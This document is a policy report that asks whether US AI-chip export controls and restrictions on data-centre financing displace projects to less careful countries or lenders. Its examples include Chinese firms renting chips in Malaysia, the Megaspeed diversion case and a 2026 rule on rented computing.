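# Whether restricting the financing or export of AI computing moves projects to less careful places

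## What it means for a restricted AI data centre to move

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of the processors that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Many governments want data centres in their own countries, and most of them need foreign chips and foreign money to get one. This gives other governments some influence over what is built and where. The United States requires a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to certain destinations, and public lenders in exporting countries choose which data centres abroad to support.

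Opponents of such restrictions often argue that a refused project goes ahead anyway, with a less careful supplier, lender or host country. If they are right, the refusing country loses a sale and the world is no safer, and may be less safe. This is a factual claim, but testing it requires a clear definition of "the project moved", which can describe several different events.

### How a large data centre abroad comes about

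A developer first needs land and electricity. *Data Centre Financing* (2026), a guide from the Loan Market Association (LMA), a trade body for lenders, identifies power as the most significant constraint on new projects, with the timing and capacity of the grid connection often determining whether a project is viable. Congested grids in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin already push developers towards secondary cities, even when no government has refused a project. How far a project can move depends partly on its use. Facilities that answer users' requests (inference) typically sit close to those users, whereas facilities that train models can go where power is cheap and plentiful, such as the Nordic countries. A planned training site is therefore easier to put in another country than an inference site.

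The developer, or its customer, then has to obtain AI chips, which are processors built to train or run AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Sending one abroad may require an export licence, a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given place or customer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences, and the thresholds are based on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments use chips to control AI because a physical object is far easier to withhold than data or algorithms, and because a small number of firms dominate several steps of chip manufacture. It also lists ways buyers can get around the controls, including diversion,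 in which a controlled item is passed to a user or country the licence does not cover, and decoupling, in which the restricted side builds its own supply chain. A buyer without a licence can also turn to remote access, which means using chips in another party's data centre over a network without owning or importing them.

Few lenders will finance a large project without a customer. Loans against the land and buildings can fund the early stage, but the big loan depends on an anchor tenant signing a long contract for the capacity. This tenant is often a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and technology companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet. In the standard arrangement, as the LMA describes it, a company that exists only for the project borrows the money, and the lenders rely on the project's revenue for repayment. They take security over the company's shares, the site, the bank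 accounts and the customer contracts. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common variant in which the hyperscaler holds a minority stake in such a company and commits to a long lease. Private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies) and other institutions hold the debt, the lease payments service it, and banks add funding lines. Investors in data centre bonds are in effect judging the tenant's credit, according to the law firm White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026).

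Losing a tenant is therefore harder for a developer to recover from than losing a lender. A developer with a strong tenant can take the same contract to another bank, but if the tenant withdraws, perhaps because the chips it wanted will not arrive, the developer has little to show any lender.

AI projects often need a separate loan for the chips. Customers of an ordinary data centre bring their own machines, but the LMA reports that developers of AI-focused sites often own the processors as well as the building. The chip loans often run for up to five years, because the chips serve as the collateral and age fast. A year's wait for a licence is therefore a real loss to a buyer, even if the licence is eventually granted.

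### What an export credit agency adds

An export credit agency is a public body that provides loans, guarantees or insurance so that foreign buyers can purchase its country's goods. The US agency is the Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM). On its page *Export credits*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, distinguishes financing support, such as direct loans, from "pure cover", meaning insurance and guarantees.

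Suppose a developer in a middle-income country wants to buy American servers with support from an export credit agency. With a direct loan, the agency lends the money itself. With a guarantee, a commercial bank lends the money and the agency promises to repay the bank if the developer does not. With insurance, the agency compensates the exporter or its bank for non-payment due to political causes (war, expropriation, a freeze on currency transfers) or commercial ones (the buyer goes bankrupt). Matray, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *The Geopolitics of Industrial Policy*, put the usual cover at close to 100 per cent for political risks and 85 to 95 per cent for commercial ones. Guarantees and insurance made up roughly 90 per cent of medium- and long-term exposure in the industry data for 2017 to 2020, although China, which lies largely outside those data, relies heavily on direct loans.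 A Western agency that refuses support therefore tends to be withholding a promise to cover losses rather than a loan, and the commercial bank may or may not lend without that promise.

The OECD Arrangement is one of two agreements that shape what these agencies do. It limits the financing terms that participants may offer on credits of two years or more, so that exporters compete on their goods rather than on cheap loans. The OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings* calls it a "gentlemen's agreement". The European Union and ten countries participate, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Korea, but China does not.

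The Common Approaches set out how an export credit agency should review a project's environmental, social and human-rights effects before committing to support it. They originated in a 1999 ministerial mandate, and their current text is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches for Officially Supported Export Credits* (2024). The adherents are the OECD countries, and the OECD's *Environmental and social due diligence* notes that the recommendation is not legally binding on them.

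### Ways to move, and ways for a refusal to end

A restricted project can change its country, its supplier, its lender, or more than one of these. When a Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia chips rents them in Malaysia, the country changes but the supplier does not. When a host government installs Huawei processors at the planned site instead, the supplier changes. When a private fund replaces a public agency, only the lender changes. But an export credit normally pays for goods from the lender's own country, so a developer who switches from American to Chinese export credit will probably switch equipment too.

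Displacement here means activity that goes to another supplier, lender or country and would not have gone there without the restriction. The party that steps in is the replacement supplier or replacement lender.

A refusal can end in four ways. The sponsors may drop the project. They may wait and build later with the original party once the licence or loan comes through, perhaps on conditions. They may find a replacement that is less careful than the party that refused, or one that is at least as careful. Dropping the project or waiting is not displacement. Switching to a replacement that is at least as careful is displacement, but the lost sale is the only damage it does among those that opponents of the restriction predict.

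It can be hard to tell whether a restriction caused a project to fail or move, because data centres often run into trouble with no foreign government involved. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found reports of delay, cancellation, difficulty in securing customers or a similar barrier in 12 per cent of them. The share was 30 per cent in Malaysia and 36 per cent in Russia. The usual causes were politics or regulation in the host country, or a lack of money, energy, skilled people or chips. A project that was already failing when it was refused a licence is therefore poor evidence that the refusal worked, and a Chinese-financed centre that would have been built anyway is poor evidence of displacement.

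### Less careful about what?

A party is less careful on a specific point if it has weaker rules or enforces the same rules less strictly. Five such points come up in disputes about AI computing, and a replacement can be laxer on one and stricter on another.

One can assess safeguards against chip diversion by looking at what buyers must report about where their chips are, and whether anyone visits the site and counts the chips against the delivery papers. Known cases of missing chips are weaker evidence than they seem, because a country with no known cases may have either no smuggling or no inspectors to find it.

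Security means protection against theft of chips, models and data, and against access by hostile states. Its observable signs are the standards the supplier or lender writes into the contract, any independent audits, which people and vendors have administrator access, and any past breaches.

Environmental and social review is the easiest point to check, because the OECD recommendation calls for documents that outsiders can read. Agencies should screen every application and sort the larger projects, and any project in or near a sensitive area, into categories A, B and C by the severity of the likely effects. For a category A project, the agency should require an impact assessment and make sure the public can read it or a summary at least 30 days before the final commitment. The review measures the project against outside standards, normally the eight performance standards of the International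 Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business. An observer can therefore ask whether an assessment exists, when it appeared and what monitoring followed. Membership alone is weaker evidence, because in exceptional cases an agency may support a project that misses the standards if it reports its reasons to the OECD's export credit group, and the public sees only aggregated information about such cases.

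The same recommendation has agencies screen loans of any size for a high likelihood of severe human-rights impacts, such as forced labour, threats to life or large-scale resettlement. Its definition of social impacts covers the communities directly affected and the people who work on the project. That definition is less suited to a concern specific to computing, that a tenant may use the machines to watch or repress people far from the site. Assessing that risk would require checking the limits on use in the tenant's contract, who the customers are, and whether the operator has ever cut off a customer.

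Oversight of AI developers means that some responsible government can find out who is training what in the data centre, and can intervene. Two signs of it are what the host country requires developers to report and the nationality of the operator, the company that runs the data centre. Nationality matters because international law allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records for their home government, verify AI companies' commitments and enforce rules. They add that a state needs enforcement power, a cooperative company and suitable international agreements to turn its legal claim into actual control.

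### A small model of the break-even point

The displacement rate, D, is the displaced activity divided by the activity the restricted party lost because of the restriction. If a government stops 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity, and 40 MW that nobody would otherwise have built then go up elsewhere, D is 0.4.

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Call the capacity that the restriction takes away R, the harm per unit under the careful party h, and the harm per unit under the less careful party k. Without the restriction, total harm is h × R. With it, D × R units go ahead at a harm of k each, which makes k × D × R. The restriction raises total harm only if the second figure is larger than the first. R cancels, and the condition becomes

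D > h/k.

Take 100 MW refused, 40 MW displaced, h = 1 and k = 2. Harm falls from 100 to 80, even though the displaced projects are twice as harmful per megawatt as the ones they replaced. The break-even point is D = 0.5, or 50 MW. With other values of k the picture changes quickly:

| Harm per MW under the replacement (h = 1) | Total harm with 40 MW displaced (100 before) | Break-even D |
|---|---|---|
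| 1 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.20 |

One project that moved is therefore not enough to show that a restriction backfired. Critics need to show a high D, a much worse replacement, or some of both. If the replacement is just as careful, harm can rise only if D exceeds 1, meaning that more capacity is built than the restriction stopped. That is unusual but conceivable, for example if a rival lender's subsidised terms make a bigger project worthwhile. Mixed cases fall in between. If half of the 40 MW goes to an equally careful party and half to one with k = 2, total harm is 20 + 40 = 60.

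The model is crude. It puts five kinds of harm on one scale, although the ratio of h to k may differ for each, and it leaves out the benefits that the host country loses when a project does not go ahead. Megawatts are a sensible unit for environmental harm, but TPP would be better for harms that grow with computing power, because 40 MW of replacement chips deliver less computing than 40 MW of the originals if the replacements are slower. The model also leaves out changes over time. Orders that go to a replacement supplier today may fund the factory that makes the next restriction easier to escape, so a low D in the first year can rise later.

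### What should make displacement high or low

Economic theory suggests that whether a restricted data centre moves depends on the spare capacity, price and quality of replacements for the restricted financing or computing, the number of suppliers, and whether other governments join the restriction.

Spare capacity comes first because a rival that has already sold everything it can make can take on little new business, however willing it is. Chinese public finance is large. Yunnan Chen of the think tank ODI reports in *Levelling the playing field* that Sinosure, China's export credit insurer, had a total exposure of nearly $900 billion in 2022, compared with $55.6 billion for its Japanese counterpart. But these figures don't measure room for new business and aren't specific to data centres.

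How many refused buyers switch depends on the price of the alternative. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* says private credit typically costs 150 to 200 basis points (1.5 to 2 percentage points) more than bank construction debt. On a $1 billion loan, that adds $15 million to $20 million a year, which a project with a first-rate tenant could probably afford but a marginal one might not. Chinese terms can be better than those of a Western agency. According to Chen, Sinosure covers projects for up to 15 years, while OECD agencies could offer at most 8 to 10 until a 2023 reform of the Arrangement extended their limit to 15 years, and to 22 for green projects. For chips, quality also affects whether buyers switch, since a cheaper processor is a poor substitute if the tenant's software runs badly on it.

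Chips differ from money most in how many suppliers there are. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could find information on the processors used US-designed ones, while there are many lenders. Refusing chips would therefore probably move fewer projects elsewhere than refusing credit, at least for as long as US designs remain this dominant. The processor data end in the third quarter of 2024.

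If every capable supplier joins the restriction, D falls towards the level that smuggling can sustain. The best statistical evidence on what happens when only some join comes from export credit. Matray and colleagues compared how creditors react when the OECD raises its risk score for a borrowing country, which obliges members of the Arrangement to charge more. Their estimates imply that members then provide about 30 per cent less credit for each step on the scale from zero to seven. Creditors outside the Arrangement showed no statistically significant response. Matray and colleagues read the slightly positive estimate for outsiders as a possible sign that they lend more where members withdraw, but with a coefficient of 0.075 and a standard error of 0.13, the data fit a modest decrease in their lending about as well as a modest increase. The study also examined higher prices for a whole country,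 which differs considerably from refusing one project. The members' restraint was uneven too, and disappeared where lender and borrower were close political allies.

### Foreign availability in US law

US export law has long addressed a similar question. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, foreign availability exists when the Secretary of Commerce determines that an item of comparable quality is available in fact to a country from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective. Comparable quality includes function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, so a rough substitute does not qualify.

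A company whose licence application BIS has denied on national-security grounds has 90 days to claim foreign availability. It can support the claim with catalogues, production figures, photographs or eyewitness statements. The Secretary must decide within four months of the start of the assessment. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary approves the licence for the items and quantities in the application, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to refuse or the approval would itself defeat the control. The President may override the finding on national-security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the availability.

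The test for foreign availability varies with the destination. For "controlled countries", a list that includes China and Vietnam and still names Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, a quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs, and goods made inside the country count. China could pass the test by making enough comparable chips for its armed forces, even if its commercial data centres still went short. Foreign availability would then exist, but D would be low. For countries not on the list, such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, an item ordinarily does not count as available if the buyer can get it only under a comparable licence from a government that cooperates with the US controls.

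The procedure applies only to controls based on national security. It gives a yes-or-no answer about what foreign sources could supply, while D measures how much they did supply. The procedure's result does not depend on how careful the foreign source is.

### The starting position

How much investment a restriction could displace depends on who already runs data centres abroad. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 projects in 123 countries, representing $360 billion of existing and planned investment. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, those operated by US companies accounted for 56 per cent of the investment. Chinese companies operated projects worth 5 per cent of the total, or about 1 per cent excluding projects inside China. US companies had some role, as operators,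 suppliers, owners or funders, in projects worth 93 per cent of the AI investment.

These shares are rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value, and among projects with a known operator the US share was about 75 per cent. Public information on Chinese projects is scarce, so the figures probably understate the Chinese share. The search also began with a question about "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured government-backed projects over purely commercial ones.

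Even so, the map suggests which countries already had a possible replacement operator in 2024. US and Chinese companies were both present in only five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. US companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were in 8, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh.

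## Chinese firms renting restricted chips in South-east Asia

A count of data-centre operators, such as the one by Richardson and colleagues, leaves out much of what Chinese companies do abroad, because they can use data centres that others run. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence before Chinese firms can import the best AI chips, and several of the largest firms now rent those chips in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. This is the clearest case in AI of a restriction moving activity to another country, although the amount moved is uncertain.

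### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for any chip bound for China that both scored at least 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and newer H100 met both conditions. Chinese firms had been free to buy the A100 for about two years before that, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes, so some already had a stock of good chips when the controls began. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same processing performance but exchanged data more slowly, so they needed no licence.

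A year later BIS dropped the limit on data exchange. From October 2023 a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence, and chips with a lower TPP also needed one if their TPP was high enough relative to their area. The H100, at about 15,800, was far above the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400 and needed no licence until BIS restricted it in April 2025.

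The 2023 rule also required buyers headquartered in China to have a licence wherever the chips were going, so ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could not import H100s into its own building in Malaysia without one. But a Malaysian or Singaporean operator could import them without a licence and let ByteDance use them over a network.

Chinese firms could lawfully rent restricted chips in South-east Asia because US law treated shipping a chip as an export, but not using it remotely. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre operator GDS, told Asia Times that the controls do not cover the movement of data or trained models either. A company can therefore train a model in Malaysia and offer it to customers in China.

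US officials knew about this gap. BIS could have restricted foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to its export licences. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, it had not used this power, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat to national security. In May 2025 BIS did warn that supplying computing power to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction could require a licence, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial renting. According to Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" would have treated leasing to Chinese customers as a violation. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before its full restrictions took effect. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would redefine "export" to include remote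 access. Chinese companies could still rent chips until BIS issued a rule on renting in November 2026.

### How far the renting had grown

People with direct knowledge told the *Financial Times* that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Singapore and Malaysia, and that training had steadily moved there since the H20 chip was restricted in April 2025. Jacobs, who relays their account, adds that the two companies usually lease from non-Chinese operators.

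Aolani, a cloud company that started in Singapore in late 2023, has the best-documented link to ByteDance of any operator. It has leased servers with H100 chips in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Reuters, reported a far larger plan for about 500 Nvidia systems with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. These would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, some 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani then operated, which was about $100 million. Nvidia had no objection to the deal.

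Aolani's figures are consistent with an order of that size. Aolani (2026) announced in October that it had committed to about 80 MW in Malaysia that year. A system of 72 such chips draws roughly 120 to 130 kW, so 500 such systems need 60 to 65 MW before cooling. The announcement also included another 500 MW from the second half of 2027, but this is based on non-binding letters of intent, and Aolani described the future customers only as large cloud and AI companies. The announcement therefore doesn't establish that the additional 500 MW will be built or that it reflects Chinese demand.

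ByteDance plans to have 960 MW of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor by 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews, which cites the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. Alibaba's cloud arm runs six data centres in Malaysia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The sixth opened on 19 November, after the new US rule. But Alibaba's own data centres are weak evidence of access to restricted chips, because the 2023 rule requires a licence for any Chinese-headquartered buyer. They may mostly hold ordinary servers for cloud customers. Alibaba's leases with other operators would be better evidence, but they are private.

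In early October 2026 the Chinese company Tencent signed a five-year, $7 billion contract with the US firm Oracle for computing capacity equal to about 100,000 modern chips, nearly three times the number in the Aolani order. The two companies cancelled it within weeks. Neither explained why, though iG cites press reports of pressure from Beijing and Washington.

### The estimate of Chinese capacity abroad

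Most accounts use an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which warned in October 2026 that South-east Asia was becoming an offshore base for Chinese AI. Reports of the estimate differ. According to iG, the IFP estimates that remote access to foreign data centres will provide about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent a year later, and that three-quarters of those data centres are in South-east Asia. The investment bank Natixis, also citing the IFP, gives 23 per cent and 32 per cent, and puts the region's share at about two-thirds, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*.

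Lebanon24's *قيود أميركية جديدة على رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which follows an article in The Diplomat, reports that 505.8 of 794.2 MW of China's overseas AI capacity should be in South-east Asia by the end of 2026. It describes this as about three-quarters, but the figures give 64 per cent, which is close to Natixis's two-thirds. The higher share may refer to computing power, since new chips do more work per megawatt than old ones, but 64 per cent is the correct share of capacity in megawatts. If the shares can be combined, rented capacity in South-east Asia is about 15 per cent of Chinese companies' total computing capacity.

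All of these figures are estimates. The IFP itself cautions that cloud providers and data centre developers rarely disclose their customers or how much each one uses, and that Chinese companies publish little. Natixis had the same problem when it estimated how much of the operating data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. Counting only known owners and tenants, it arrived at 32 per cent. Assuming that every unknown tenant is Chinese raises the figure to 63 per cent. Its figures also cover data centres of every kind, most of which existed before anyone filled them with AI chips.

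ByteDance plans 960 MW of capacity in Johor, more than the IFP's estimate for all Chinese firms in the region. The two numbers are compatible because ByteDance's is a plan for 2027 that may include ordinary servers, while the IFP's is the AI capacity it expects in 2026. Adding up announcements will overstate how much computing has moved.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, which would be equivalent to 2.5 million H100s. A B200 does somewhat more than twice the work of an H100, so the 36,000 B200s in the Aolani order would make up between 3 and 4 per cent of China's total. This is a lot for one customer of one operator, but it does not replace what Chinese firms might have bought at home without the controls.

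### What else drew data centres to Malaysia

Malaysia's data-centre boom began before the US chip controls existed. Singapore, short of land and power, halted new data centres between 2019 and 2022, so developers started to build across the border in Johor. Singapore still rations new capacity. The Nation Thailand reports that the country's latest application round, which closed in March 2026, offered only 200 MW on top of about 1,000 MW of existing capacity. New sites there must also use at most 1.3 units of electricity in total for each unit that reaches the computers. Singapore's pause was also a restriction, and it moved projects to a neighbour with looser limits on energy use. It would have brought many data centres to Johor even without the US chip controls.

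Malaysia was also an attractive place to build. Industrial electricity costs at most half as much as in Singapore, according to ServerNews, and the government offers tax relief and a single office for permits. In Malay Mail's *Power play* (2026), Michael Freeman of the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend points to the country's standard permits and predictable power and water supplies. By February 2026 Malaysia had more than half of the combined capacity under construction in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam.

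US companies also wanted that capacity. Vietnam Investment Review's *Regional cooperation crucial as Southeast Asia’s AI boom accelerates* reports that large cloud companies had invested more than $50 billion in South-east Asia by early 2026. Amazon and Oracle have each put $6 billion into sites along the Strait of Malacca, and Microsoft and Google $2 billion each. Lebanon24 puts total investment in Malaysian data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. That total does not measure how much investment the chip controls displaced, because it includes the American projects and those that Singapore turned away.

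Some of the computing capacity that Chinese firms rent in South-east Asia would have gone there even without the restrictions. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China and needs inference capacity near them. According to the report that Reuters summarised, it plans to use the Aolani chips partly for research outside China and partly to meet growing demand from customers around the world.

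From 2026 onwards, Beijing's own policy can also lead Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Chinese authorities asked the large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, as Asia Times reports. A company that rents H200s abroad for this reason is not doing so because of US controls, though the controls are still the reason for renting newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the United States prohibits the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese customers and reportedly caps H200 licences at 75,000 chips per customer, while no such cap applied to remote access.

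Two observations suggest that the controls moved a good deal of work. The shift abroad sped up just after BIS restricted the H20, the best chip Nvidia could then sell in China without a licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the later bans, kept training its models in China. If cheap Malaysian power were the main attraction, it should have drawn DeepSeek too. But DeepSeek is only one company, and it also differs from ByteDance in working closely with Huawei's engineers and having no comparable foreign business to serve.

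### Data that would isolate the effect

To estimate how much computing the controls have moved to Johor, a researcher would need the contracts, or at least a register listing each tenant's parent company, the type and number of chips, the date of signature, and whether the machines train models or answer requests. The researcher could then compare Chinese tenants with other foreign tenants in the same place. In an invented example, Chinese tenants grow from 20 to 300 MW of AI chips between 2023 and 2026, while other foreign tenants triple their capacity. If the Chinese tenants had also tripled theirs, they would have reached 60 MW, so the best estimate of what the controls moved there would be the remaining 240 MW.

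The comparison would be stronger if the excess appeared only in chips above the US thresholds and were larger among firms without a stockpile. Even then, the estimate could be too high, because Chinese tenants may have outbid other tenants for scarce power and buildings. In that case, the controls would also have slowed growth in the comparison group.

That gives only the numerator of the displacement rate. The denominator is the capacity that Chinese companies would have installed at home with unrestricted access to US chips, which nobody can observe. Suppose that the IFP's 794 MW is right and that all of it left China because of the controls, an assumption that favours the critics. The displacement rate would then exceed one half only if the controls had prevented less than about 1,600 MW of construction inside China. The IFP figures imply that China's total AI capacity at the end of 2026,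 at home and abroad, is around 3,300 to 3,500 MW, so the loss could plausibly be above or below 1,600 MW.

### Are the host countries less careful?

Comparing Malaysia with China weakens the criticism that the controls moved computing somewhere laxer. If the chips had not gone to Malaysia, the companies using them would have preferred to have them in China, where US officials could not count them or easily learn what the companies were training. The US has more influence in Malaysia, because operators there need its permission to get the next generation of chips.

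The host countries appear to oversee AI developers less carefully than the United States does. Chinese firms could also lawfully rent from data centres on US soil, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that closing only the foreign route would push them towards the American one. It says they prefer to rent abroad because Washington has more legal and practical means of gathering intelligence at home. If so, weaker oversight is part of the reason they rent in South-east Asia. Hpone Thit Htoo's *Beyond the Matrix*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, suggests more broadly that under-regulated infrastructure in the region may be helping Chinese models to catch up with American ones. The narrowing gap between the models is poor evidence for that, because better algorithms and stockpiled chips could also have produced it.

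The four main hosts have different laws on diversion. A strategic trade law lets a government require a permit before sensitive goods leave or pass through the country, and punish those who ship without one.

| Host | Law on strategic trade | Capacity linked to China (Natixis) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Established export-control law | About 15% |
| Malaysia | Established law, plus a permit rule for AI chips since July 2025 | Over 45% |
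| Thailand | A law exists, but its implementation is incomplete | Over 45% |
| Indonesia | No dedicated law; scattered customs and trade rules | No separate figure |

Thailand stands out because it has both a large Chinese share and an unfinished system. Indonesia matters for the future because ByteDance has reportedly considered a cluster of more than 7,000 B200 chips there.

Malaysia's permit rule applies to anyone who exports high-performance US AI chips from the country or ships them through it. The government introduced the rule under pressure from the United States, which had threatened an additional 25 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods to stop evasion of the chip controls, according to a Chinese consultancy that iG quotes. Malaysia had gained from displaced projects, but it became more careful about chip diversion within about two years of the 2023 controls. A Chinese company that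 rents chips in Johor still needs no permit, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

Enforcement is harder to judge than the text of the law. In February 2025, Singapore's police arrested three men over sales of servers with Nvidia chips that had gone on to Malaysia, according to the research institute Pacific Forum. In November 2026, Singapore's government said it does not condone companies that use their association with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). That statement stops short of promising to enforce US controls as if they were Singapore's own. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has told operators to follow the US rules if they want US chips, but says the government has received no documented evidence that tenants re-exported advanced chips to China.

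Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years had passed through South-east Asia. He included both smuggling and renting that was legal at the time, so his claim does not show how much diversion the host countries tolerated.

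Singapore is stricter than Malaysia on the environment, but the gap is narrowing because Johor has tightened its requirements for water and power use. The comparison on security is less clear. ServerNews reports that Aolani's data centres contain many Chinese-made components, including optical communications equipment, which might worry a US agency but hardly matters to a Chinese tenant.

### The Megaspeed affair

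Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, is the best-known case of suspected diversion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* recounts Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025 and had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. Megaspeed also leased computing power to Chinese customers, which was lawful, but some of the chips themselves are alleged to have gone to China.

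US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. The public evidence comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, implies that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. If the count is right, chips are missing from those buildings, but they could be outside China, since Megaspeed also has a subsidiary in Thailand. The company denies wrongdoing, says it complies with US export controls, and announced on 12 November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and take an inventory of its chips. The investigations in Singapore and the United States were still open when BIS acted.

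On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. It cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, which is a lower standard than proof that they had done so. BIS will deny their licence applications by default. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had provided financing to a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

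The listing's reach is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, observed that it lacks the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. BIS rejects his reading and says nobody may now lawfully export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed, wherever the chips were made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

Lax enforcement against diversion was partly the US government's choice, and better trade laws in Thailand or Indonesia would not have changed that. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. BIS did not blacklist the company until 17 months after that, when press reports about ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed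 executive had made the case a political scandal. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* adds that BIS had added no companies to the list since October 2025, and that the administration had held off listing more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

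## The November 2026 rule on rented computing and the lenders' response

The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its chip controls to rented computing through an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November. Within ten days of its release, lenders had delayed or declined loans for data centres in Malaysia and Thailand.

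The earlier controls had moved some Chinese computing out of China and into neighbouring countries. The new rule applies in every country except the United States, so it is a test of what happens when a government also restricts the places where its earlier controls had sent computing. The evidence so far covers only the first few weeks.

### A licence duty that depends on the tenant

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

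The threshold is low. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre with 758 of them exceeds the limit of 12,000,000. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the figure for Nvidia's newer B200 at 334. The 36,000 B200s that Aolani reportedly planned to install for ByteDance would come to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold. Without a licence, Aolani could give ByteDance new capacity equal to four of the 500 systems in that order.

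BIS adds up the computing power that all the listed companies receive at one site, or across "linked" sites that share work as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid the duty by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Several small leases with unconnected operators seem to fall outside the duty, as long as each stays below the limit. Such leases might suit a company with many separate small jobs, but they would be a poor way to train a large model, which needs the chips to work together.

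The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are. Under US export law, "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness that one is highly probable, and BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The checks extend to the customers' own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary even when the data centre's customer is, for example, a Singaporean company, if that company trains models for a Chinese one or provides models to it.

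The duty also continues after delivery. If an operator installs H100s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if someone else imported the chips.

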